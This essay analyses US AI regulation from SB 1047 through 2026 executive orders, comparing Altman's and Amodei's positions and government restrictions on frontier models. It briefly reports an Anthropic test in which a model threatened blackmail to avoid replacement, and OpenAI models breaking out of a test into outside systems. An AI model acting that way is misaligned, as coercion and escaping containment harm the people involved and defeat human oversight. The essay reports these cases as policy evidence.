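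Among academics, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li opposed it. Most investors who spoke out were hostile. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, told Wiener that the bill would create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles", and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called its requirements "premature". Brookings (2024) found that some opponents had misrepresented which developers the bill covered, what its shutdown rule required and what counted as perjury.

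Several California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions on open models. A week later, eight members, including Lofgren, urged Newsom to veto the bill. Democrats on the House science committee also wrote to the Assembly's speaker, arguing that the evidence did not support so restrictive a law. OpenAI cited Lofgren and her colleagues in its own letter, so by late August companies and politicians were drawing on each other for support.

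### What the veto message objected to

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) disagreed with those who saw "no problem here to solve" and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for "a major catastrophe" before acting.

Newsom's main complaint was about the bill's scope. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. He added that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

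Newsom also wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He praised federal work on "demonstrable risks" and pointed to more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days. Much like the House Democrats' argument, this favours action against harms that already exist. But a trajectory analysis is a study of where capabilities are heading, so Newsom was not asking Wiener to prove that present models could cause a catastrophe. Newsom did not mention the forecast he had received from Amodei five weeks earlier.

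Wiener had exempted existing models to reassure developers, but Newsom treated the narrow coverage as a defect. A broader bill would have met that objection but confirmed the fears of the start-ups that opposed the narrow one. In a statement published by California Senate District 11, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill because it "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He also said that the veto left developers facing "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", which was a slight exaggeration because Biden's reporting rule was still in force.

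Newsom was right that size is an imperfect guide to danger. Biden's order had partly addressed this by setting a lower threshold for biological models, and Newsom could have asked for the same. His point about basic functions is weaker, because the bill required a developer to test and secure the model as a whole, even if people later used it for trivial tasks. The laws he preferred, which addressed deepfakes and other known harms, were no substitute for a law on catastrophic risk.

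### Who influenced the veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, as the companies opposing it wanted, but he rejected OpenAI's main argument against the bill. He wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, and he disagreed with those who said the state had no role in matters involving national security.

Newsom's complaint about high-risk uses is easier to trace to industry. In June the California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, had objected that the bill regulated "AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications". Google and Meta made the same objection. Newsom could have reached this view independently, since the European Commission had based its first draft of the AI Act on the same view in 2021, but he had certainly heard it from the companies.

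Economic worry may have mattered more than any of these arguments. Newsom began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and opponents had warned for months that they might leave. If he feared losing these employers, he had reason to veto the bill whatever he thought about computation thresholds. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes "an intense lobbying campaign by the tech industry". Lobbying on both sides was so heavy that Newsom said the bill had "created its own weather system" (*California's AI Act Vetoed*, Communications of the ACM).

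Wiener, Anthropic and LeCun all believed that current models were limited, so this belief did not divide the two sides, but it did help determine the bill's contents. Wiener relied on it when he promised that the bill would cover no existing model. Critics could therefore accuse him of ignoring the risks people already faced.

### Anthropic's eighteen-month deadline

On 31 October 2024, a month after the veto, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months because "the window for proactive risk prevention is closing fast". As evidence, it cited how quickly models were improving on two standard tests.

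SWE-bench measures how many real software problems a system can solve. Anthropic's Claude 2 solved 1.96% in October 2023, the AI coding agent Devin solved 13.5% in March 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% in October 2024, 25 times Claude 2's score a year earlier. On the hardest section of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the best score rose from 38.8% in November 2023 to 77.3% in September 2024, when OpenAI's o1 came within four points of human experts. Anthropic also quoted the UK AI Safety Institute's finding that several models answered science questions about as well as people with PhDs.

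These figures are good evidence of fast progress in coding and science, but only indirect evidence of danger, because answering an exam question about biology is much easier than making a weapon. On weapons, Anthropic wrote that the extra help a model gave, compared with existing software and internet tools, was "still relatively small" but "growing rapidly". The post gave no figures for that growth. Anthropic's admission that the help was still small counts in its favour, since a company trying only to frighten lawmakers would have left it out. The admission also shows that the case for urgency depended on extrapolating a trend.

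In 2023, Anthropic's Amodei had forecast to the Senate a substantial biological risk between July 2025 and July 2026. In August 2024, he estimated that serious misuse was one to three years away, which meant between August 2025 and August 2027. The earliest date had moved back by one month and the latest by 13 months.

The post proposed basing laws on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which relies on capability thresholds. Companies would have to publish similar policies and the results of their risk evaluations, with some way to verify them. This would avoid Wiener's difficulty, because the rules would cover any model that proves dangerous, present or future. It would also make Anthropic's existing practice the legal standard, so compliance would cost its competitors more. The company preferred a federal law, with state laws as a "backstop".

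Anthropic's eighteen-month deadline passed on 30 April 2026. By then the EU's rules for general-purpose models applied, but the Commission could not yet enforce them. In California, Newsom had signed SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor to SB 1047, in September 2025. Before the signing, KQED reported that the bill would require the largest developers to disclose their safety protocols and report critical incidents within 15 days. Anthropic had requested the same reporting period in 2024. Electe's *Anthropic Urges Proactive AI Regulation as Technology Advances* states in an editor's note of June 2026 that "no unified US federal framework materialized". Biden's reporting rule, which was in force when Anthropic set its deadline, no longer applied.

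Anthropic later came to favor stricter regulation. In June 2026, its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) called transparency alone "not sufficient" and again proposed a federal law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the company wanted governments to back that blocking power with fines tied to global revenue. Two years earlier, it had asked California to drop most enforcement before harm occurred. Anthropic asked for more prescriptive rules 22 months after Amodei told Newsom that they might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years".

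## 2025: from asking for licences to warning against delay

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, almost two years after he had asked it for a licensing agency. President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI that January. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired the Commerce Committee hearing, which was titled "Winning the AI Race". Altman testified with Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which runs data centres for AI.

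### What Altman said in 2025

In his testimony, Altman had almost stopped saying that current models were limited. He told the senators that ChatGPT had been "a curiosity" in 2023 but that more than 500 million people now used it each week. He said some scientists were two or three times as productive with it. According to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025), he also said that researchers at the national laboratories had found earlier models interesting but were calling newer ones, such as o3, a "legitimate game changer". When Amy Klobuchar asked about hallucinations, the false statements that models make up, he said that OpenAI had not entirely solved the problem but that "users are smart". In December 2022 he had warned users not to rely on ChatGPT for anything important.

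Altman's forecast had become much bolder. In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), he said OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. He gave three trends as evidence. A model's intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. The price of using a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year. Computers once took 20 years to beat people at a new test, but now take one or two. The first trend means that each equal gain in intelligence requires multiplying the resources, so it was also an argument for the $500 billion of data centres that OpenAI and its partners planned to build.

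| Subject | Altman in May 2023 | Altman in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Current models | Useful, but "relatively weak and deeply imperfect" | Already changing science, business and education |
| Arrival of AGI | "May take a long time" | By January 2029 |
| Government approval before release | A licensing agency for models above a capability threshold | "Disastrous" |
| Safety standards | Compulsory tests and independent audits | Industry works them out first, and a government body may then adopt them |
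| Main danger | "Significant harm to the world" from the industry | Unnamed "new risk areas", and losing the lead to China |

Altman said "disastrous" in reply to a leading question from Cruz, who asked how harmful it would be to create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process" and gave California's SB 1047 as an example of what to avoid. Cruz said the bill had been "overwhelmingly defeated", although only Newsom's veto had stopped it and it would not have required a licence. Altman did not correct him. Smith, who had praised Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing framework in 2023, agreed that pre-approval requirements would slow innovation.

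Lima-Strong goes too far in summarising the exchange as Altman calling it disastrous to make developers vet their systems before release. Cruz had asked about government approval, and Altman later told John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, that outside testers were "a critical part" of OpenAI's process. Altman was rejecting the licence and not the testing, though in 2023 he had recommended a licence and wanted the tests to be compulsory.

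He could have told Cruz that licences would be wrong for current models but necessary for AGI, which is almost exactly what he had told Senator Hirono in 2023. Instead, he did not mention any threshold, even though by his own forecast the models he had once wanted to license were now less than four years away.

### What the senators asked

Senators in 2025 asked mainly about electricity, building permits, chips and China, whereas most had asked about harm in 2023. Cruz asked every witness whether America or China was winning, and Altman replied that America led by "not a huge amount of time". When Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, asked him to describe a country with a patchwork of state AI laws, he said it would be "quite bad" and that he could hardly imagine complying with 50 sets of rules. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S* (Goldman, 2025) described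 the senators as "largely friendly and deferential".

Senators still raised present harms, but catastrophic risk had nearly disappeared from the discussion. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wanted to protect children from the mistakes of the social media era. Klobuchar asked about deepfakes, and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked about biased software that decides on mortgages and job applications, which he called real harms "happening right now". Smith mentioned the use of AI to create a pandemic, but only in answer to a question about exporting chips. John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, asked about the "singularity". Altman said that AI would become capable of things "we can't quite wrap our heads around" and that people should approach it with "humility and some caution", but nobody asked him what that caution would require.

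Democrats had moved too. In 2023 Peter Welch had told Altman that nobody should build an AI system without a licence. In 2025 Brian Schatz of Hawaii said he did not think anybody on his side was proposing European-style approval before release.

Altman's forecast of AGI within four years led lawmakers at this hearing to favour building AI quickly over regulating it. The forecast could have supported either response, but Altman and Cruz tipped it towards building by adding that China was close behind and that rules would slow America down.

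### Whether Altman led the change or followed it

Most of the evidence suggests that Altman followed the politicians. Trump had already revoked the federal reporting rule. Cruz spoke before any witness and told the committee to choose between American "entrepreneurial freedom" and the "command and control policies of Europe". He had co-written an article on the subject the year before, which Smith mentioned at the hearing. When Altman spoke, he said that Cruz had inspired him to abandon his prepared remarks, and told a story about growing up with a computer in St. Louis.

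In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guesses that Altman was doing his best to represent his business and "fit in with the vibes". That is plausible, but OpenAI had started to change its position well before Trump's election. In November 2023 Altman said the next couple of generations of models would need no heavy regulation, and in August 2024 the company opposed SB 1047. The new government made it easier for him to drop the one strict proposal he had left.

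OpenAI also needed more from Washington than it had in 2023. Altman asked the committee for faster permits, more power stations, visas for researchers and certainty about what data OpenAI could use for training. Goldman notes that nearly a fifth of the company's staff now worked in sales, and that half of those who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by the previous summer. Altman's own explanation to Schatz was that "as I've learned more about how the world works", he had become more afraid that policy could go too far.

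Altman probably still had some effect. His request for licences in 2023 made it easier for senators to propose them, and in 2025 he gave opponents of licensing the word "disastrous" to quote.

### The complaint that he understated the danger

Mowshowitz complained that Altman had acted "as if AI poses no major downside risks", including unemployment and loss of human control. He quoted the policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who contrasted the hearing with Altman's 2023 warning that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong".

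The charge is too strong on unemployment. Altman told Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, that this technological revolution might differ from earlier ones in its speed and that the change to jobs "could be pretty fast". Unprompted, he also raised concerns about people relying on chatbots for emotional support and about AI systems that come to know their users' whole lives. When Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman answered, "No, I think some policy is good."

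A defender could add that the hearing was about competition and that Altman answered the questions he was asked. There is also a serious argument against requiring approval before release. Altman said that OpenAI's European customers often had to wait for new models, even safe ones, because of a long pre-release process. If an American licence caused similar delays and Chinese developers faced none, people around the world might adopt Chinese models, and the United States would have less say over how AI is built. A government that believes this could reasonably accept more risk at home.

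That argument is weaker for the few models that might do irreversible harm, which were the ones Altman had wanted to license. A delay of some months does the most harm when the race is close and AGI is near, but so does a mistake. In 2023 he thought licensing was worth the delay. He gave the senators no new evidence about safety to explain why he had changed his mind. In his written statement, where he could choose what to discuss, he gave the risks a short paragraph and named none of them.

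### The ten-year moratorium

Cruz ended the hearing by asking the witnesses whether they would support "a 10 year learning period" on state AI regulation or some other form of preemption. Altman said he was not sure what a learning period meant, but that "one federal approach focused on light touch" sounded great. Within days the House Energy and Commerce Committee had put a version of the proposal into Trump's budget bill. According to the text Mowshowitz quotes, no state or local government could enforce any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. Because the ban was on enforcement, it would have suspended existing laws as well as new ones.

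Earlier disputes had been about where to draw a line between weak and strong models. The moratorium made no such distinction and would have protected hiring software and a future superintelligence equally. If it had become law in July 2025 and Altman's forecast had been right, states would have been unable to regulate AGI for at least its first six years. Congress could still have passed a federal law, but the bill did not contain one.

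Amodei opposed the moratorium in a New York Times article in June. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* quotes him as calling it "far too blunt an instrument". He wrote that AI might change the world fundamentally within two years, and that "in 10 years, all bets are off". A moratorium without a federal plan, he argued, would leave the country with "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop".

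Amodei also used a current model as evidence, whereas in 2024 Anthropic had still been arguing mostly from trends. In a test a few weeks earlier, Anthropic's latest model had learned that a user was about to replace it. The model had access to emails about the user's affair and threatened to reveal them to his wife unless he changed his plans. In the extract in OODA Loop's *Anthropic C.E.O.: Don't Let A.I. Companies off the Hook*, Amodei stressed that this had not happened in the real world. The result was an unflattering fact about a product Anthropic was selling, though a staged test cannot establish how often a model would do such a thing in ordinary use.

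Amodei and Altman therefore agreed that AI was about to become far more powerful but disagreed about what lawmakers should do. Their proposals differed less than their tone. Amodei wanted a federal law requiring developers to publish how they test their models and respond to the results, and he accepted that it could replace state laws. He also praised Trump's policies on chip exports and data centres. The disagreement was about timing, since Amodei would have let states act until a federal standard existed, whereas the moratorium would have stopped them before there was one. As in 2024, Anthropic was asking for a legal requirement that it already met.

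### What moved the votes

On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition. Neil Chilson, quoted in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, also by Mowshowitz, says once Republican leaders knew they had lost, they intended a unanimous vote to reunite their party, and that the real contest was "really close". Cruz voted to remove his own provision. The only senator to vote against removal was Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who, by Chilson's account, had hardly been involved.

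Before the vote, a reporter had counted three Republicans as likely opponents, and Cruz could not lose another unless he found a Democrat to replace them. The senator who mattered most was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had spoken up for musicians at the 2023 hearing. She first agreed with Cruz to shorten the ban to five years and make exceptions for laws such as those protecting children. She then withdrew from the deal, saying the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", in a statement quoted in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025). *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (Axios, 2025) gives her main motives as Tennessee's AI laws and her long campaign for a federal law on children's safety online. *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, from Senator Blackburn's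 office, explains that one of those state laws, the ELVIS Act, stops people from using AI to copy a musician's voice.

Other Republicans distrusted the companies. AP's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* reports that the activist Mike Davis denounced an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists" on Steve Bannon's show. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had first proposed a moratorium in 2024, told AP that hostility to the big technology companies was "the differentiating factor". Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) calls the moratorium the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, and White House advisers also supported it.

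Seventeen Republican governors opposed the ban, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a Senate Commerce Committee statement from its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell. She also counted 40 state attorneys general as opponents, while Blackburn counted 37.

Cruz had tied the moratorium to federal grants for AI and broadband because a Senate rule keeps most non-budget matters out of budget bills. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that this backfired, because opponents warned that states that regulated AI could lose their share of $42 billion for broadband as well as of the $500 million meant for AI.

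Amodei's argument about the speed of AI is harder to find in the debate. The closest match is a post, quoted by AP, from Marjorie Taylor Greene, a House Republican from Georgia. She wrote that nobody knew what AI would be able to do within ten years and that giving it free rein was "potentially dangerous", though she could have reached that view without reading him. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* reports that some opponents also objected to restricting states while the technology was changing so fast. But Mowshowitz's *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* says that hardly anyone voiced fears of catastrophe, and he had every reason to notice such fears because he shares them.

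The moratorium is a useful case because the companies disagreed about it in public. Microsoft and Meta wanted it, Anthropic opposed it, and Anthropic's side won. Yet the senators who decided the matter talked about children, musicians, federalism and the power of large companies, concerns that would have applied however capable the models of 2025 were.

### GPT-5 and the opposite message

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. Altman told reporters that talking to GPT-3 had been like talking to a high school student, GPT-4 a college student and GPT-5 a "PhD-level expert". He quickly added that the model was not AGI, according to Albergotti (2025), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-5, calling it 'major upgrade' from previous models*. This introduction was nearly the reverse of the one he gave GPT-4, and the contrast allows a rough test. If calling models limited lowers regulatory urgency, calling one an expert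 should raise it.

Gaia Marcus, who directs the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that more capable models made comprehensive regulation "even more urgent". But many users were disappointed with GPT-5. The software that chose which version of the model answered each question malfunctioned, and users were annoyed by usage limits and found the model's personality cold. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that the backlash forced OpenAI to bring back an older model, GPT-4o. The BBC's correspondent, who had tried GPT-5 early, thought it "more an evolution than revolution".

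Two days after the launch, David Sacks, Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted his post in full and endorsed it. Sacks referred to "the latest releases" without naming GPT-5. He argued that five American companies kept overtaking one another with models of similar ability, whereas the pessimists had expected one model to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become godlike. He added that AI still needed people to set its goals and check its work, so predictions of mass unemployment were as "overhyped as AGI itself". He conceded that the situation could change.

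Sacks was right that no company had taken a clear lead. But a race can be close even when the whole field is moving quickly, and one company could still take a sudden lead later, when AI can do more of the research itself. Some dangers also don't depend on a single winner. If a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, five companies with such a model would be harder to supervise than one. Sacks's claim that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives is also hard to reconcile with the blackmail test that Amodei had described two months earlier.

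Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* argued that the launch had done real damage. It said that people expected a new GPT number to mean a much larger model, but that GPT-5 was a refinement, and the public had wrongly concluded that AI was reaching its limits. GPT-5 fell exactly on the existing exponential trend in the research group METR's graph of how long a task AI systems can complete. The newsletter predicted that policymakers would notice the talk of a slowdown and that preparing for advanced AI would "seem less urgent".

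This is a reasonable account of how overselling can backfire. Users could check Altman's comparison for themselves within minutes, and many of them judged progress in general by that one product. But it is weak evidence about policy. Sacks had publicly supported the moratorium in June, so GPT-5 was a new argument for a position he already held. California's lawmakers do not appear to have relaxed either, since Newsom signed SB 53 the next month.

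### California's SB 53 and the December order

SB 53 avoided much of the earlier dispute about present and future models. Supporters and critics of SB 1047 had argued about which models could be dangerous enough to keep off the market. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to make disclosures and report incidents, which they can do whether or not their current models are harmless.

Industry still resisted regulation. Transformer reports that the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, urged Newsom to oppose the bill, along with four others. OpenAI, which had tried to lighten the European Union's AI rules in 2022, wrote to him suggesting that California treat the company as complying with state law because it had signed the EU's code of practice for AI.

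The law resembles what Amodei had recommended in June, when he wrote that state laws should be "narrowly focused on transparency and not overly prescriptive or burdensome". During the debate over SB 1047, Anthropic had also asked for less enforcement before any harm had occurred. Anthropic therefore probably had some influence on the law, but Newsom had also commissioned advice from academics after vetoing SB 1047, and he had his own reasons to prefer a milder bill.

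Amodei's idea that a federal transparency standard could replace such laws had critics inside Trump's circle. Dean Ball, who had just left the White House, said in an interview quoted by Transformer that no American would think it just for companies to win preemption and protection from lawsuits merely by publishing some documents, and called the idea "complete insanity". Trump had asked for a preemptive framework that summer, and Ball insisted that it would not look like the moratorium.

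In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws without waiting for Congress to pass a federal one. He argued that heavy regulation could stifle the industry while it competed with China and that the country needed a single approach, much as Altman and Cruz had argued in May. According to AP, the order directs the administration to list problematic state laws for the attorney general to challenge, and states with such laws could lose broadband funding. The same funding threat had helped defeat the moratorium in July, but the order did not need a Senate vote.

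## January to August 2026: companies call present models dangerous and Washington restricts them

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on "powerful AI", by which he means systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He thought they might be only one or two years away, the kind of forecast he had made since 2023. But the essay also describes dangers from models that Anthropic was already selling, and in it he wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than it had been in 2023.

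### What Amodei said about models already on sale

Amodei worried most about biological weapons. Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested its models might double or triple a person's chance of success in several relevant areas. He believed models without safeguards were now approaching the point where they could help someone with a science degree in a field other than biology through the whole process of making one. Anthropic had therefore added filters to block dangerous answers. For some models, these filters accounted for nearly 5% of the cost of answering users.

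Amodei nevertheless asked for few new laws. He wanted companies to publish their safety practices, as California's SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act required. He wrote that much stronger action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". He favored restraint mainly because regulation burdens people who doubt the risks and might be right, and because badly aimed rules provoke a backlash. He made a partial exception for biological weapons, where he thought the time for a targeted law "may be approaching soon".

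The danger Amodei described called for more than a duty to publish a safety plan, which does not stop a company from removing its filters. He feared that competitors would remove theirs to save money. He may have asked only for what he thought politicians would accept, since he complained in the same essay that enthusiasm for AI's opportunities was driving many political decisions. Quartz was less flattering, writing that the essay "also reads as a positioning statement" for Anthropic as the one lab that voiced its worries publicly.

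### Anthropic limits access to Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it had no plans to release its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

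Anthropic offered better evidence for its caution than OpenAI had when it withheld GPT-2 in 2019. It described flaws that programmers had since repaired, including one that had survived for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. For many unrepaired flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a text. The hash does not reveal the text, so attackers cannot learn from it, but anyone who sees the text later can check Anthropic's claim by confirming that the two match.

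The announcement also helped Anthropic commercially. It advertised the model's record scores on coding tests, and partners would pay for access after using their free credits, which were worth up to $100 million in total. But the company was giving up general sales of its best model, which it would be unlikely to do for publicity alone.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* credits the April disclosure with pushing the Trump administration into "an unprecedented role as industry gatekeeper". Anthropic had also been discussing the model's abilities with US officials, who therefore did not have to rely on the public announcement.

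### The June executive order

In late May, the White House abruptly postponed the signing of an order on AI security, to which it had invited leading executives, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump signed an almost identical text on 2 June, but it let the government examine a new model for up to 30 days, rather than up to 90, before its developer gave it to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials had wanted 14 days.

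*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary system. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then offer the government early access to those models and work with it to choose the partners who would get them next. The order rules out reading its section on this system as authority for compulsory licensing or clearance.

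Unlike Biden's 2023 reporting rule, Trump's order was voluntary and its threshold was secret, but that threshold depended on an ability an existing model had already demonstrated. The order was also narrower in one respect, because it would not cover a model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking.

The order's contents suggest that Mythos Preview was the main reason for it. The order's provision for early access, which lets selected partners protect critical infrastructure, is almost exactly what Anthropic had arranged in April. Amodei's January warning had concentrated on biological weapons, which the order does not mention. Officials therefore seem to have responded more to what one model could do than to his general argument about risk. But Amodei had also written in January that AI-led cyberattacks, including state espionage, were already happening, so the administration may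 have had other reasons to act.

Altman was in Washington that week. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 4 June, in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, that Altman was urging lawmakers to reject any requirement for government approval before a model's release. He asked them instead to give the Commerce Department more money for testing and more scientists who understood cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security.

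In a policy agenda published on 3 June, OpenAI (2026) asked Congress to require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, to evaluate the most capable models. OpenAI thus accepted compulsory government testing of present models. Altman, who had called prior approval "disastrous" in 2025, still opposed letting the results decide whether a company could release a model, even after Mythos Preview and the new order.

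### Fable 5 is withdrawn and GPT-5.6 is delayed

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and described it as a "Mythos-class" model. Fable 5 was the public version of Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview. Fable 5 passed sensitive cybersecurity requests to a weaker model.

Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this an escalation in the use of export controls, which normally restrict what companies may send abroad. Anthropic disabled the models for all customers, presumably because it could not reliably tell which customers were foreign nationals. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026).

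Anthropic's models were not yet available again when OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a few organizations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Officials had found GPT-5.6's capabilities similar to those that led to the restrictions on Anthropic, Nolan reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

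Government assessment is therefore the most likely immediate cause of the limits on GPT-5.6. The cause of the action against Fable 5 is less clear. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) attributes it to concerns about the models' security capabilities, which could have come from a new test result or simply from alarm at the release. Anthropic had given officials some reason for alarm by writing in an earlier update, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, that a general release of Mythos-level abilities would need very strong safeguards that it had "yet to develop". An official who remembered this could fairly have asked whether the safeguards on Fable 5 were good enough.

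Two other shocks became public in July, too late to have caused any of these steps. One was Kimi K3, a Chinese model close to the frontier that anyone could download. In the other, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into outside companies' systems. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* calls the restrictions on both companies "improvised regulation" and traces them to fears about cyberattacks.

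On 10 June Amodei asked for a government power to block dangerous models, while Altman had just lobbied against approvals. Within little more than two weeks, Washington had restricted both companies' newest models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Neither Altman's lobbying nor Amodei's public thanks for the executive order prevented this. The models' abilities seem to have mattered more than what either man wanted from the government. Anthropic suffered more, because it had to withdraw models that customers were already using, but that could be because Fable 5 was already on sale when officials acted and GPT-5.6 was not.

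### Licensing in practice

Some critics had expected the voluntary system to become compulsory. On the day the restrictions on GPT-5.6 became official, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank FAI, argued that the June order had in practice created an involuntary system of prior approval and cited both companies' models as proof. In August the liberal Center for American Progress agreed in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which called the framework voluntary "in name only" and said that the administration had reportedly finished it early that month but declined to publish it. In October the legal publication Lawfare also called it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

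The June order is weak evidence for this conclusion on its own, since it disclaims licensing and the 12 June action relied on separate export-control powers, before the agencies had finished designing the voluntary system. The conclusion depends on how companies could be expected to behave afterwards. A developer that has seen the government take a rival's best model off the market has a strong reason to volunteer its next model for testing and accept the limits officials suggest.

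The arrangement was in one way harsher than a licence, because in 2026 a company could not read the threshold that determined whether its model was covered. A licensing law would normally set out criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed an independent body to run such a system in 2023. In response to the order against its models, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire.

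Publishing a detailed test of hacking ability might help attackers. That could justify keeping the test questions secret, but it is a poor reason to hide the rules for what happens to a model that fails. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* adds that any threshold, whether a public number or a secret assessment, should be only a first screen. It recommends further checks on dangerous abilities, important changes made after training and how widely a company releases its model.

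### Three written proposals

On 17 June, while Anthropic's two models were still suspended, Trump met Altman, Hassabis and other AI business leaders in Evian, France, at a meeting of the G7 and partner countries. Nine days earlier, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that an international organization should coordinate the leading AI projects and be able to slow them when necessary. Amodei had proposed a coalition of democracies that would agree on compatible safety standards and share chips with one another while denying them to adversaries.

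Amodei made his proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published two days before the action against Fable 5. He wrote that "now the risks are clearly here". He said he had previously asked only for transparency because few policymakers would listen while AI looked like an ordinary consumer technology, and because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take. He cited Collingridge's dilemma and argued that laws written in 2023 or 2024 might have imposed useless paperwork while missing the main risks.

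His own record gives this argument some support. In January he had emphasized cyberattacks less than biology, because they were much less likely to kill people and easier to defend against. Three months later, a model's hacking ability became the first danger to prompt government action. A law that followed his priorities closely might have required the wrong tests. But a general duty to test models and report the results would have caught either danger, so his argument counts against detailed early rules more than against early rules of any kind.

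By July Hassabis and Altman had also published plans.

| | Amodei | Hassabis | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model for the new body | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft | The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises stockbrokers | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| Who runs it | A US government agency, possibly using private testers | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | A US-led international forum |
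| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, if the company earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research | Frontier models before release | Frontier models, through certification of companies and countries |
| Main power | Block a release or reverse it | Voluntary review at first; later, keep models that fail out of the US market | Deny access to frontier models and markets |

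Amodei's plan is the clearest about present models. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives the plan's computation threshold, which is the same as the European Union's and a tenth of the one in California's SB 1047. Even GPT-4 had probably crossed it. Independent experts would test covered models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could also reverse a release, so the rules would apply to models that people were already using.

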